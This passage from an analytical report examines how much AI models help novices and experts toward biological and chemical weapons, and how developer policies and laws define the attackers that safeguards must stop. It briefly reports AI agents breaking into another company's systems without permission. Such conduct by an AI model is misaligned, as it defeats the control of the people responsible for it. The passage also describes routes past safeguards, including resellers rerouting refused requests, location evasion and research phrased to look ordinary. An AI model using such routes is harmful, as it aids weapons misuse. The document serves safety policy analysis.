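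Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results of that test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a harmless virus and received safety training but no protocols. The models ran without classifier guards.

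Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, though the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

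Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have had no effect, or even hindered novices modestly, but they are unlikely to have tripled novices' success on such tasks.

The participants' difficulties support the view that expertise helps people use a model. Models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to move one's hands.

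The trial was also less sensitive than planned. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but far fewer did, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 77 forecasters and specialists surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, also guessed far too high, predicting 12% and 27%.

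The result cannot be extended to 2026 models, which are considerably stronger, or to experts, whom the trial excluded. The trial also left out much of what would stop a real attacker, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

Novices gain much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts without models on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The ratio of this 4.16 to the 1.4 from the laboratory is meaningless because they measure different things, but a novice can clearly know far more with a model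 and still be unable to do the laboratory work.

The results of planning exercises have changed quickly. In 2023, researchers at RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with a model and plans they wrote with only the internet. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people who used its Claude 4 models without safeguards wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with fewer critical failures, than people with only the internet. Models may also have become more helpful with laboratory work since mid-2025, but no comparable laboratory result for 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. A newer trial, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared novices using the company's Beam model with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. It covered only planning, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

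### Trained scientists with a stronger model

Developers have begun to shift the focus of their tests from whether models help novices to whether they help experts. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company's assessment therefore depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work.

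Anthropic published several such tests in June 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that reports how it tested the model. In one exercise, three plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, all with doctorates, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

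If a model can erase specialists' advantage, many more scientists could do specialist work. But there were only six teams, and all of them used the model, so perhaps these generalists were better at the task to begin with.

In another exercise, which more closely resembled the threat, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. In a chemical exercise, seven chemists used the model and three, a very small control group, had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift for the chemists who used the model. Across its scientific tests, Anthropic found that people with more expertise benefited more from the model.

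Anthropic concluded that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare specialists needed for novel weapons. The model was poor at producing new ideas and recovering from serious mistakes, and it went along with plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In September 2026, it reached the same conclusion about the successor, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

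Both parts of the judgement can be true, because a model can help a specialist a great deal without being able to replace one. The uplift matters more than the threshold for the design of safeguards, because a team that already has a good specialist doesn't need a replacement and may need only faster work and fewer dead ends to succeed. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since it restricted advanced biology in Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model, even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

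All these exercises stopped at written designs, and Anthropic could not check before release whether the designs would work. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that measures how much a model helps trained scientists. One obstacle is that experts differ so much that two small groups of them are hard to compare. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* suggests having each expert do one task with a model and a matched task without it, so that each serves as their own control.

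### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. All five involved working scientists.

| Who used Claude | What they sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, some with military ties, who used a reseller's platform | Help with a grant application for work on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Claude's classifiers blocked the requests, and the platform sent refused requests to a competitor's model |
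| A researcher in a region where Anthropic offers no service | Planning and data analysis for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | The classifiers confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| A customer of another reseller, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory | A grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it because the project aimed to weaken the virus |
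| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A collection of venom molecules and a way to optimise them, mainly for painkillers and other medicines | The work went ahead largely unimpeded until Anthropic banned the account |
| A researcher in a national research programme | Redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | The work went ahead largely unimpeded until Anthropic banned the account |

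Anthropic found that the users had evaded its regional restrictions, and it could often tell where they worked or who supported their research. It could not determine what the work was for, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, which is suspicious but not proof. Hiding one's location is even weaker evidence, since nobody in an unsupported region can use Claude without doing so. The scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme in which thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had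 used the models to develop such weapons, which the evidence does not establish.

The cases weaken the idea that states have no use for a model, because people in state-supported research went to some trouble to get one. But scientists everywhere want help with grant applications, and wanting a tool doesn't show that a project would fail without it. The cases are also a poor guide to how many attackers are experts, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, and a novice's blunt request for a weapon is less notable when the model refuses it. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

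In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons. The researchers apparently did not need a jailbreak, since their requests looked like normal science. A safeguard can therefore hold up well against skilled jailbreakers and still let the model give an expert useful help. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

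### From failure to success

The attacker to plan for is one who would fail without a model but succeed with it, and this is not necessarily the strongest attacker. A state that would have built its weapon anyway gets it sooner with a model. The probable sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, an anthrax researcher, would have gained almost nothing. A novice may get a much better plan from a model and still fail in the laboratory.

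The attacker who gains from a model's help is at present most likely to be someone with laboratory training who lacks a specific piece of knowledge, or a small group of such people. The evidence for this is indirect, and none of it shows a trained scientist succeeding in the lab because of a model. Novices in the Hong trial mostly failed even with models. Anthropic's testers got more from Mythos 5 the more they knew, and Anthropic's generalist biologists did at least as well as specialists.

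Saving time can also allow an attack to succeed that would otherwise have failed. If a model cuts months of work to a few days, a small group working in secret may finish before it runs out of money or patience, or before the police find it.

The claim that safeguards against mass-casualty weapons must withstand experts is therefore right about domain expertise, up to a point. These safeguards must withstand people who can ask good questions and use the answers, but who may have only ordinary skill at jailbreaking. A developer that tested only with brilliant jailbreakers who knew no biology would miss these attackers. So would a developer that prepared only for a foreign intelligence service, which might steal the model's weights and bypass the safeguards. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5 by stealing the weights or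 by similar means, and better refusals would not prevent that.

Which attackers gain from a model's help may change as models improve and laboratories become more automated. If novices start to succeed, their numbers will matter a great deal. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models, which may give some warning that novices are starting to succeed.

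## How developers' policies and laws match attackers to harms

A developer that knows which attackers its model would help must still decide which attackers its safeguards must stop, including how good at jailbreaking those attackers may be. The policies that developers publish on their models' most dangerous capabilities are the natural place to record this decision. Most of these policies describe in some detail whom the model would help but don't specify whom the safeguards must stop.

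Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, comes closest to filling the gap. OpenAI has two such documents, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Large developers also faced two sets of outside rules in late 2026. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers can also sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

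| Document and harm | Who gains | Whom the safeguards must stop | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background | Individuals and relatively small teams | A strong argument that they will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Attackers in general, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | The same kind of argument, to a higher standard |
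| Anthropic, automated research | Nobody in particular | All users, including those backed by top-tier states, and malicious employees | The same kind of argument, covering employees as well |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novices making known weapons | Not specified | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Experts making novel weapons, or a model working without people | Not specified | No standard yet, so OpenAI must halt development until it has written one |
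| OpenAI, hacking, High and Critical | Mostly not specified | Not specified | As for biology and chemistry at the same level |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Small organisations (hacking); novices and experts (weapons) | Not specified | A written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| EU Code of Practice | "Malicious actors" | Not specified, though safeguards must hold up under adversarial pressure | A report showing that risks meet the developer's own criteria |
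| SB 53 | Not specified | Not specified | A published framework, which the developer must follow |

Anthropic's entries for whom the safeguards must stop come from its recommendations to the whole industry. Its own promises are weaker.

### Anthropic's recommendations to the industry

Anthropic's policy lists capability thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plan and what it thinks every leading developer should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it uses them to guide its planning and lobbying.

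A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people, such as those with an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model argue convincingly that neither access to the product nor theft of the model's weights would much raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams". Anthropic expects this to require safeguards that are hard to get past reliably and sustainably, along with precautions against opportunistic theft.

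The threshold concerns people with basic technical training, but the recommendation sets no upper limit on expertise. Read literally, it requires safeguards that also stop a relatively small team of experts, such as five virologists. This matters because the evidence so far suggests that trained people gain more from current models than novices do. Anthropic's classifier, designed to stop novices, let through most of the toxin research described earlier. If a small expert team with harmful aims got such help, and it made a catastrophe significantly more likely, the classifier would fail Anthropic's recommended test even though it worked as designed.

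For novel weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, Anthropic considers a model that could replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier. The team using it might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities, but none of the few hundred specialists in the world whom it would otherwise need. Anthropic recommends safeguards that would make even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. The developer would also need to protect the model's weights to roughly SL4, the second-highest of five security levels proposed by RAND, an American research organisation.

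A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research. It would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. At that point, a developer should argue that no user becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a top-tier state. It should argue the same for malicious employees, including the chief executive.

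A further threshold concerns sabotage by AI systems themselves, so it involves no human attacker.

These recommendations are a graded requirement, in which safeguards must stop stronger attackers as the harm gets worse, from small teams to well-staffed groups to states. But the grading may reflect the difficulty of the attack more than its severity, as in the earlier invented example. A novel weapon takes a well-resourced team to build, even with a model's help, so Anthropic could have arrived at much the same list by asking only which attackers a model would help at each threshold.

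For automated research, Anthropic lists states among the users a developer must consider, but it expects the same safeguards as for novel weapons, described in almost the same words. Well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model "reliably", which leaves room for occasional success. Anthropic doesn't say how much more it would take to stop a state. To protect model weights from theft, it says developers should plan for the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Actors inside such a regime need not count as threats to one another's weights.

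### What Anthropic promises to do itself

For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which it first switched on in May 2025. They include classifier guards, exemptions from those guards for trusted users, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security for the model weights. In a post announcing version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the ASL-3 standard for deployed models mainly concerns attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise". Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation to the industry for known weapons, but does not guarantee it.

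Anthropic's plan for novel weapons begins with protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model to cover the most likely routes to such a weapon. Anthropic will also identify the most worrying routes and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. It does not promise that the protections will withstand well-resourced attackers. It says it expects to meet the industry recommendation for known weapons, but does not say this for novel ones. The minimum it promises against a team with millions of dollars is therefore a safeguard as strong as the one it built to stop people with modest means, applied to more uses.

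This is only a minimum, and Anthropic may do better. How it interpreted the ASL-3 standard in practice depends on tests that come later. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised, and Anthropic has recommended a graded requirement without promising to follow one.

Anthropic attributes the difference to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build strong safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time models reached the higher thresholds. It concluded that a single company would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve high robustness against misuse by states. RAND has described its top security level, SL5, as not currently possible.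 Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

The explanation is stronger for stolen weights than for jailbreaks. A company may need a government's help to keep a foreign intelligence service out of its computers, but it can make its own classifier guards stricter without anyone's permission. Stricter guards do less good, though, if attackers can switch to another developer's model. One of the resellers in Anthropic's September report sent the requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model. A developer that refuses much of advanced biology to stop expert teams also loses honest scientists to its competitors, and the world gains less safety because the expert teams can switch too. This is a reason for common standards, and for each developer to say how strong its safeguards are meant to be so that the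 others can match them.

Anthropic has committed to reporting the gap. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting the recommended standards. The most recent report, listed on Anthropic's page of policy updates, appeared in August 2026.

However, Anthropic largely assesses its own handling of weapons risks. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for one, or if a report on a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold omits information a reader would need. An annual outside audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does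 not assess the outcome. Anthropic's commitments to delay a model also depend on the automated-research threshold, so crossing only the novel-weapons threshold would not trigger them. Anthropic stresses that it remains free to pause anyway.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, promised stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of capability. It described the nearer levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced many of the specific controls in ASL-3 with outcomes to achieve, and clarified which attackers its security for the model weights had to stop.

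In March 2025, Anthropic added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In May, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its ASL-3 security must stop. According to the policy's changelog, the danger at the ASL-3 threshold came from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and only a few employees would be able to steal the weights. This applies the kind of expected-harm argument described earlier to a real attacker, which developers rarely do in public. The change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put it into effect, so the argument deserves careful checking. It seems sound for weapons that novices might make, but it would be much weaker for novel weapons, where one well-resourced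 buyer of stolen weights could be enough.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, dropped fixed lists of controls for future levels because Anthropic had found them "overly rigid". It instead describes the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should cover.

In May 2026, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy made the most important change for novel weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" attackers develop such weapons. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce specialists. In its changelog, Anthropic says only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

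There is a good case for the new wording. Almost any capable model helps a team of scientists, if only by writing their code and summarising papers, and "significantly" doesn't specify where ordinary help ends. On a two-year project, a model that saves two weeks helps and so does one that saves a year, so two honest assessors could draw the line in very different places. Anthropic had already complained that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected, and that it sometimes couldn't tell whether a model approaching one had passed it. Replacing a specialist is a more definite event. The new threshold also uses a fixed comparison with what the team could have done with only the best AI models of 2023. If each new model were compared with the previous one instead, it would look harmless because the previous one was nearly as good.

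The case against the new threshold, as noted earlier, is that a model can make an attack much more likely without replacing anyone. The threshold also requires help at every stage, including designing the agent, checking that it works, preparing it and spreading it. A model that was brilliant at design but poor at preparation would not meet it, even if the team already had someone who could do the preparation. A model can normally give significant help before it can replace someone, so models are likely to meet the new threshold later than the old one.

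Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 the month after the change. It judged that the model had not crossed the new threshold, but it also found that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is very close to the old wording. Mythos 5 may not have crossed the old threshold either, because that threshold also set conditions on the weapons, and nothing published shows that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid finding that it had. But an outsider cannot tell how much the conclusion depended on the model and how much on the new wording. Anthropic could have removed this doubt by giving its judgement under both wordings.

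The effect on safeguards was probably smaller than the effect on public understanding. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, but Anthropic restricted advanced biology in Claude Fable 5 without having crossed it. The threshold also determines what Anthropic tells governments and competitors about how dangerous its models have become, and a later warning to them could do harm.

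### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, High is the novice threshold described earlier, and OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it could be connected to laboratory equipment and make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human help. OpenAI associates High with more frequent terrorist attacks by non-state groups, and Critical with the possibility of millions of deaths.

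In OpenAI's framework, as in Anthropic's policy, the people who gain from the model become more expert as the harm gets worse. But OpenAI never names whom the safeguards must stop. A model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and the framework doesn't specify whether they must stop a novice who spends an afternoon trying or one who has hired a professional jailbreaker.

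OpenAI does consider attackers when it measures what a model can do. Its testers should approximate the most that an attacker in its threat model could get out of the model, using the best settings and tools available. An attacker also appears, without much definition, in the appendix on misuse safeguards, where OpenAI gives professional hackers and terrorists as examples. There, a developer can show that it has dealt with each plausible route to severe harm by establishing at least one of these claims:

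- Users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitors stop misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- The people who have access will not misuse the model.

Each claim depends on a different part of attacker strength. The claim about refusals depends on how good attackers are at jailbreaking. Monitoring must be faster than the attack and cope with people who open new accounts after a ban. Restricting access to trusted people works only if impostors cannot pass the identity checks. OpenAI suggests measuring red-teamers' "success per resources". This is the right measure because it relates what attackers achieve to the resources they use, but OpenAI does not say how many resources an attacker should need.

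OpenAI may have that figure internally, because its staff are supposed to choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and a threshold it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, then judges whether the safeguards are enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. So OpenAI may set a demanding standard for one launch, but the framework doesn't oblige it to set the same standard for the next.

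Another developer's behaviour can also lower the requirement. If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledges the change, that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. The required strength would then depend partly on what competitors release, and could change even if the harm and the attackers stayed the same.

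The framework set no standard for models at the Critical level. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. This rule was first tested in hacking, when OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI held back some of its larger training runs, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted the largest paused run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's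 first model at the Critical level in hacking.

Continuing smaller-scale work is not a halt in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could answer that in early August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and that the new requirements were the missing standard. The first answer fits poorly with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which OpenAI reports having treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The second is more persuasive, but it means that OpenAI wrote the standard for the most dangerous level in a few weeks, after it had already built the model that needed it. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's hacking abilities. It does not seem to have published a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* by November 2026.

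### Experts who want known weapons

The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives more detail about whom a model would help. For hacking, the *Preparedness Framework* mostly describes what a model can do, while OpenAI's Tier 2 covers substantial help to small organisations. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Tier 2 covers helping a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Tier 3 covers helping an expert create a novel one, or a model that needs no human help.

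This leaves out the expert who wants a known weapon. The closest description is in Tier 1, the lowest, which covers a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts", though this may refer only to small reductions in those barriers. If a model gave a trained chemist a lot of help with a known nerve agent and a novice very little, no higher tier would clearly apply. The *Preparedness Framework* has the same gap. Anthropic's industry recommendation for known weapons would cover the chemist once a model had crossed the threshold, but that threshold depends on what people with basic training can do.

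The gap matters if trained people gain before novices do, as the limited evidence suggests. A developer could then follow its policy carefully and still have no special safeguard when the first dangerous group begins to benefit. If novices always gained at least as much as experts, the gap would not matter much, because a safeguard for novices would already be in place by the time experts gained anything, although it might not be aimed at the questions experts ask.

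OpenAI's standard of proof is closer to an expected-harm calculation than "sufficiently minimize" is. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm, wants safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk", and does not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. It must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. An attacker stronger than expected would be one such condition. But OpenAI publishes no figure for acceptable risk, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

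### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, Google DeepMind set its threshold for weapons at a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, the company prepares a safety case showing that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. The threshold describes the resources of the people the model would help, and resources are only part of an attacker's strength. Google DeepMind did not specify how much jailbreaking effort its safeguards must withstand.

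Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 listed the spread of known weapons to people of low and moderate skill separately from the development of novel weapons by highly skilled people. Meta would not release a model that still gave these people significant help towards such an outcome after Meta had added its safeguards. OpenAI credits the framework with influencing its own choice of which capabilities to track.

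xAI took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 and set a number. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. The number is easy to check, but its value depends on who is asking. If an attacker could reword a request 20 times, and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a monitor might notice someone who asks the same thing 20 times. Even so, a refusal rate tells readers little about safety until they know how persistent the attacker is.

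All these texts date from 2025, and developers revise such policies often, so newer versions may be more specific.

### What the laws require

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code sets an attacker strength for misuse safeguards. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how a model contributes to it, for example by giving expert-level assistance with a biological weapon. "Expert-level" describes the assistance, not the person who receives it. A large developer must publish how it sets its thresholds, reduces the risks and decides whether its measures are adequate. It could comply with either a uniform or a graded requirement for attacker strength.

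The EU Code goes further and calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. When developers test for dangerous capabilities, they must match the ability of relevant attackers to get results out of the model. For the security of the weights, they must state which attackers their measures are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code has no equally direct requirement for jailbreaks, which is odd because a developer that has identified the relevant attackers for its capability tests already has most of the information it would need.

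New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic groups it with California's SB 53 and the EU Code as rules that require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. Even that stricter version did not specify how strong an attacker the safeguards had to withstand.

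Legislators have some reason not to specify how strong an attacker safeguards must withstand. They know less than developers do about jailbreaks, and a law that specified 100 hours of expert effort might be out of date within a year. But a law that holds developers to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. If a company promises that its safeguards will withstand a team with $1 million and six months, a tester can prove it wrong by breaking them on a smaller budget. A promise only to keep risk acceptable is much harder to disprove. Perhaps partly for this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI each describe how they meet these laws in a document separate from their main safety policy, although both companies give the simpler explanation that the laws and the policies differ in scope.

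### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

Zach Stein-Perlman noticed the missing standard as soon as OpenAI published its current framework. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he found the new structure more sensible than the previous one, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally "don't say anything about level of assurance", so the framework is not much of a commitment. For example, suppose that red-teamers need 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak in each of two developers' models. Both developers would be following the rule if one decided that this sufficiently minimises the risk and released its model, while the other decided that it does not and spent three more months on safeguards.

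OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claimed that the new version had "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The claim is partly justified. OpenAI now has to list the ways a severe harm could happen, match each one to safeguards, report how well they work and assess the risk that remains. It also abandoned its earlier method of rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards on, which it came to see as flawed. These changes improve the instructions for gathering evidence but do not specify how much evidence is enough.

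Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, criticised OpenAI's decision in the same revision to stop tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed out that OpenAI's earlier Critical level had described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and he doubted that society could adapt to that even with advance notice. Decisions like this can weaken a graded requirement without any change to the safeguards, because the developer no longer counts the harm as severe.

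Anthropic's wording is also open to Stein-Perlman's objection, because "strong argument", "significantly more likely" and "reliably" all leave room for judgement. Anthropic admits this, noting that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

The developers' main defence is that nobody can yet justify a precise level. Anthropic says it cannot specify in much detail in advance which tests will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will then be needed. Its experience with biology supports this. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower studies were not much help, because stronger models had appeared by the time they finished. OpenAI similarly says that many of its example safeguards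 need further research. In a later essay on common industry standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have "sufficient safeguards" before going past each new capability threshold, and accepted that interpreting such a standard would always take some judgement.

This defence is persuasive against demands for a single number. To calculate how many hours of delay are enough, as Clymer and colleagues did for their imaginary developer, a company needs an attempt rate, which for biological weapons is close to a guess. A number based on a guess can be worse than admitting uncertainty, particularly if the company then treats reaching that number as proof of safety.

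But a developer can describe the attacker its safeguards must withstand even if it is unsure what level is right or how to test for it. For example, OpenAI could state that its High safeguards for biology must withstand a novice with $30,000, six months and access to any jailbreak on sale. Critics could then argue that the novice should have a year, and red-teamers would know whom to imitate. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry already describe attackers in words, with footnotes on the money and training they might have.

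Developers seem to be moving towards fuller arguments for safety, but not yet towards specifying which attackers their safeguards must withstand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases and a review at each stage, from training to release, of whether the company's combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Much of that work concerns models that act without permission, which became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A safety case for misuse has to specify an attacker, because red-teamers cannot measure how long safeguards would delay an attack without deciding who is attacking.

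A developer might worry that publishing the attacker's budget would tell criminals how much to spend. Anthropic's policy already addresses this by letting the company redact a public Risk Report for public safety if it discloses each redaction. The company shares the full text with at least 200 employees and any outside reviewers.

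## What biological and chemical safeguards have been shown to withstand

A developer whose policy doesn't specify an attacker still has to assume one when it builds its safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* is the fullest public account of a developer doing this for weapons. It dates from May 2025, when the company first switched on its ASL-3 protections. The models, classifiers and policy have changed since, but Anthropic's 2026 risk assessments use much of the same reasoning.

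### "Robust to persistent attempts"

Anthropic's policy at the time called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely ways a model could help individuals obtain and use such a weapon, and to place significant obstacles on those routes. A strict reading would cover any attempt by anybody. Anthropic rejected any duty to guard against unlikely routes, or to stop every attempt on the likely ones, because it thought the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits.

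Anthropic set no numerical target, since there are no real-world statistics on weapons made with a model's help. Instead, it committed to ending the situation at the time, in which universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. This aim is modest, since a safeguard could meet it and still be broken by a skilled professional. But outsiders can check whether such jailbreaks are still easy to find, whereas they can't check a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

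The policy's red-teaming criterion came closest to specifying an attacker. It required tests to show that people with "realistic access levels and resources" would be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic's account of the threat suggests that it had in mind people with basic scientific training, who would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Getting those answers would require what Anthropic calls a highly effective universal jailbreak, one that barely degrades the model's answers.

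Classifier guards are the main obstacle to finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic backs them up with slower monitors that check conversations afterwards, and it pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. Anyone who reports a universal jailbreak can earn between $1,500 and $26,000. Anthropic expected to fix weaknesses often within ten days, though the deepest ones might take months.

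### Seven routes past the safeguards

Anthropic described seven ways an attacker might still get significant help. It did not rank the attackers, but each way suits a particular kind of person.

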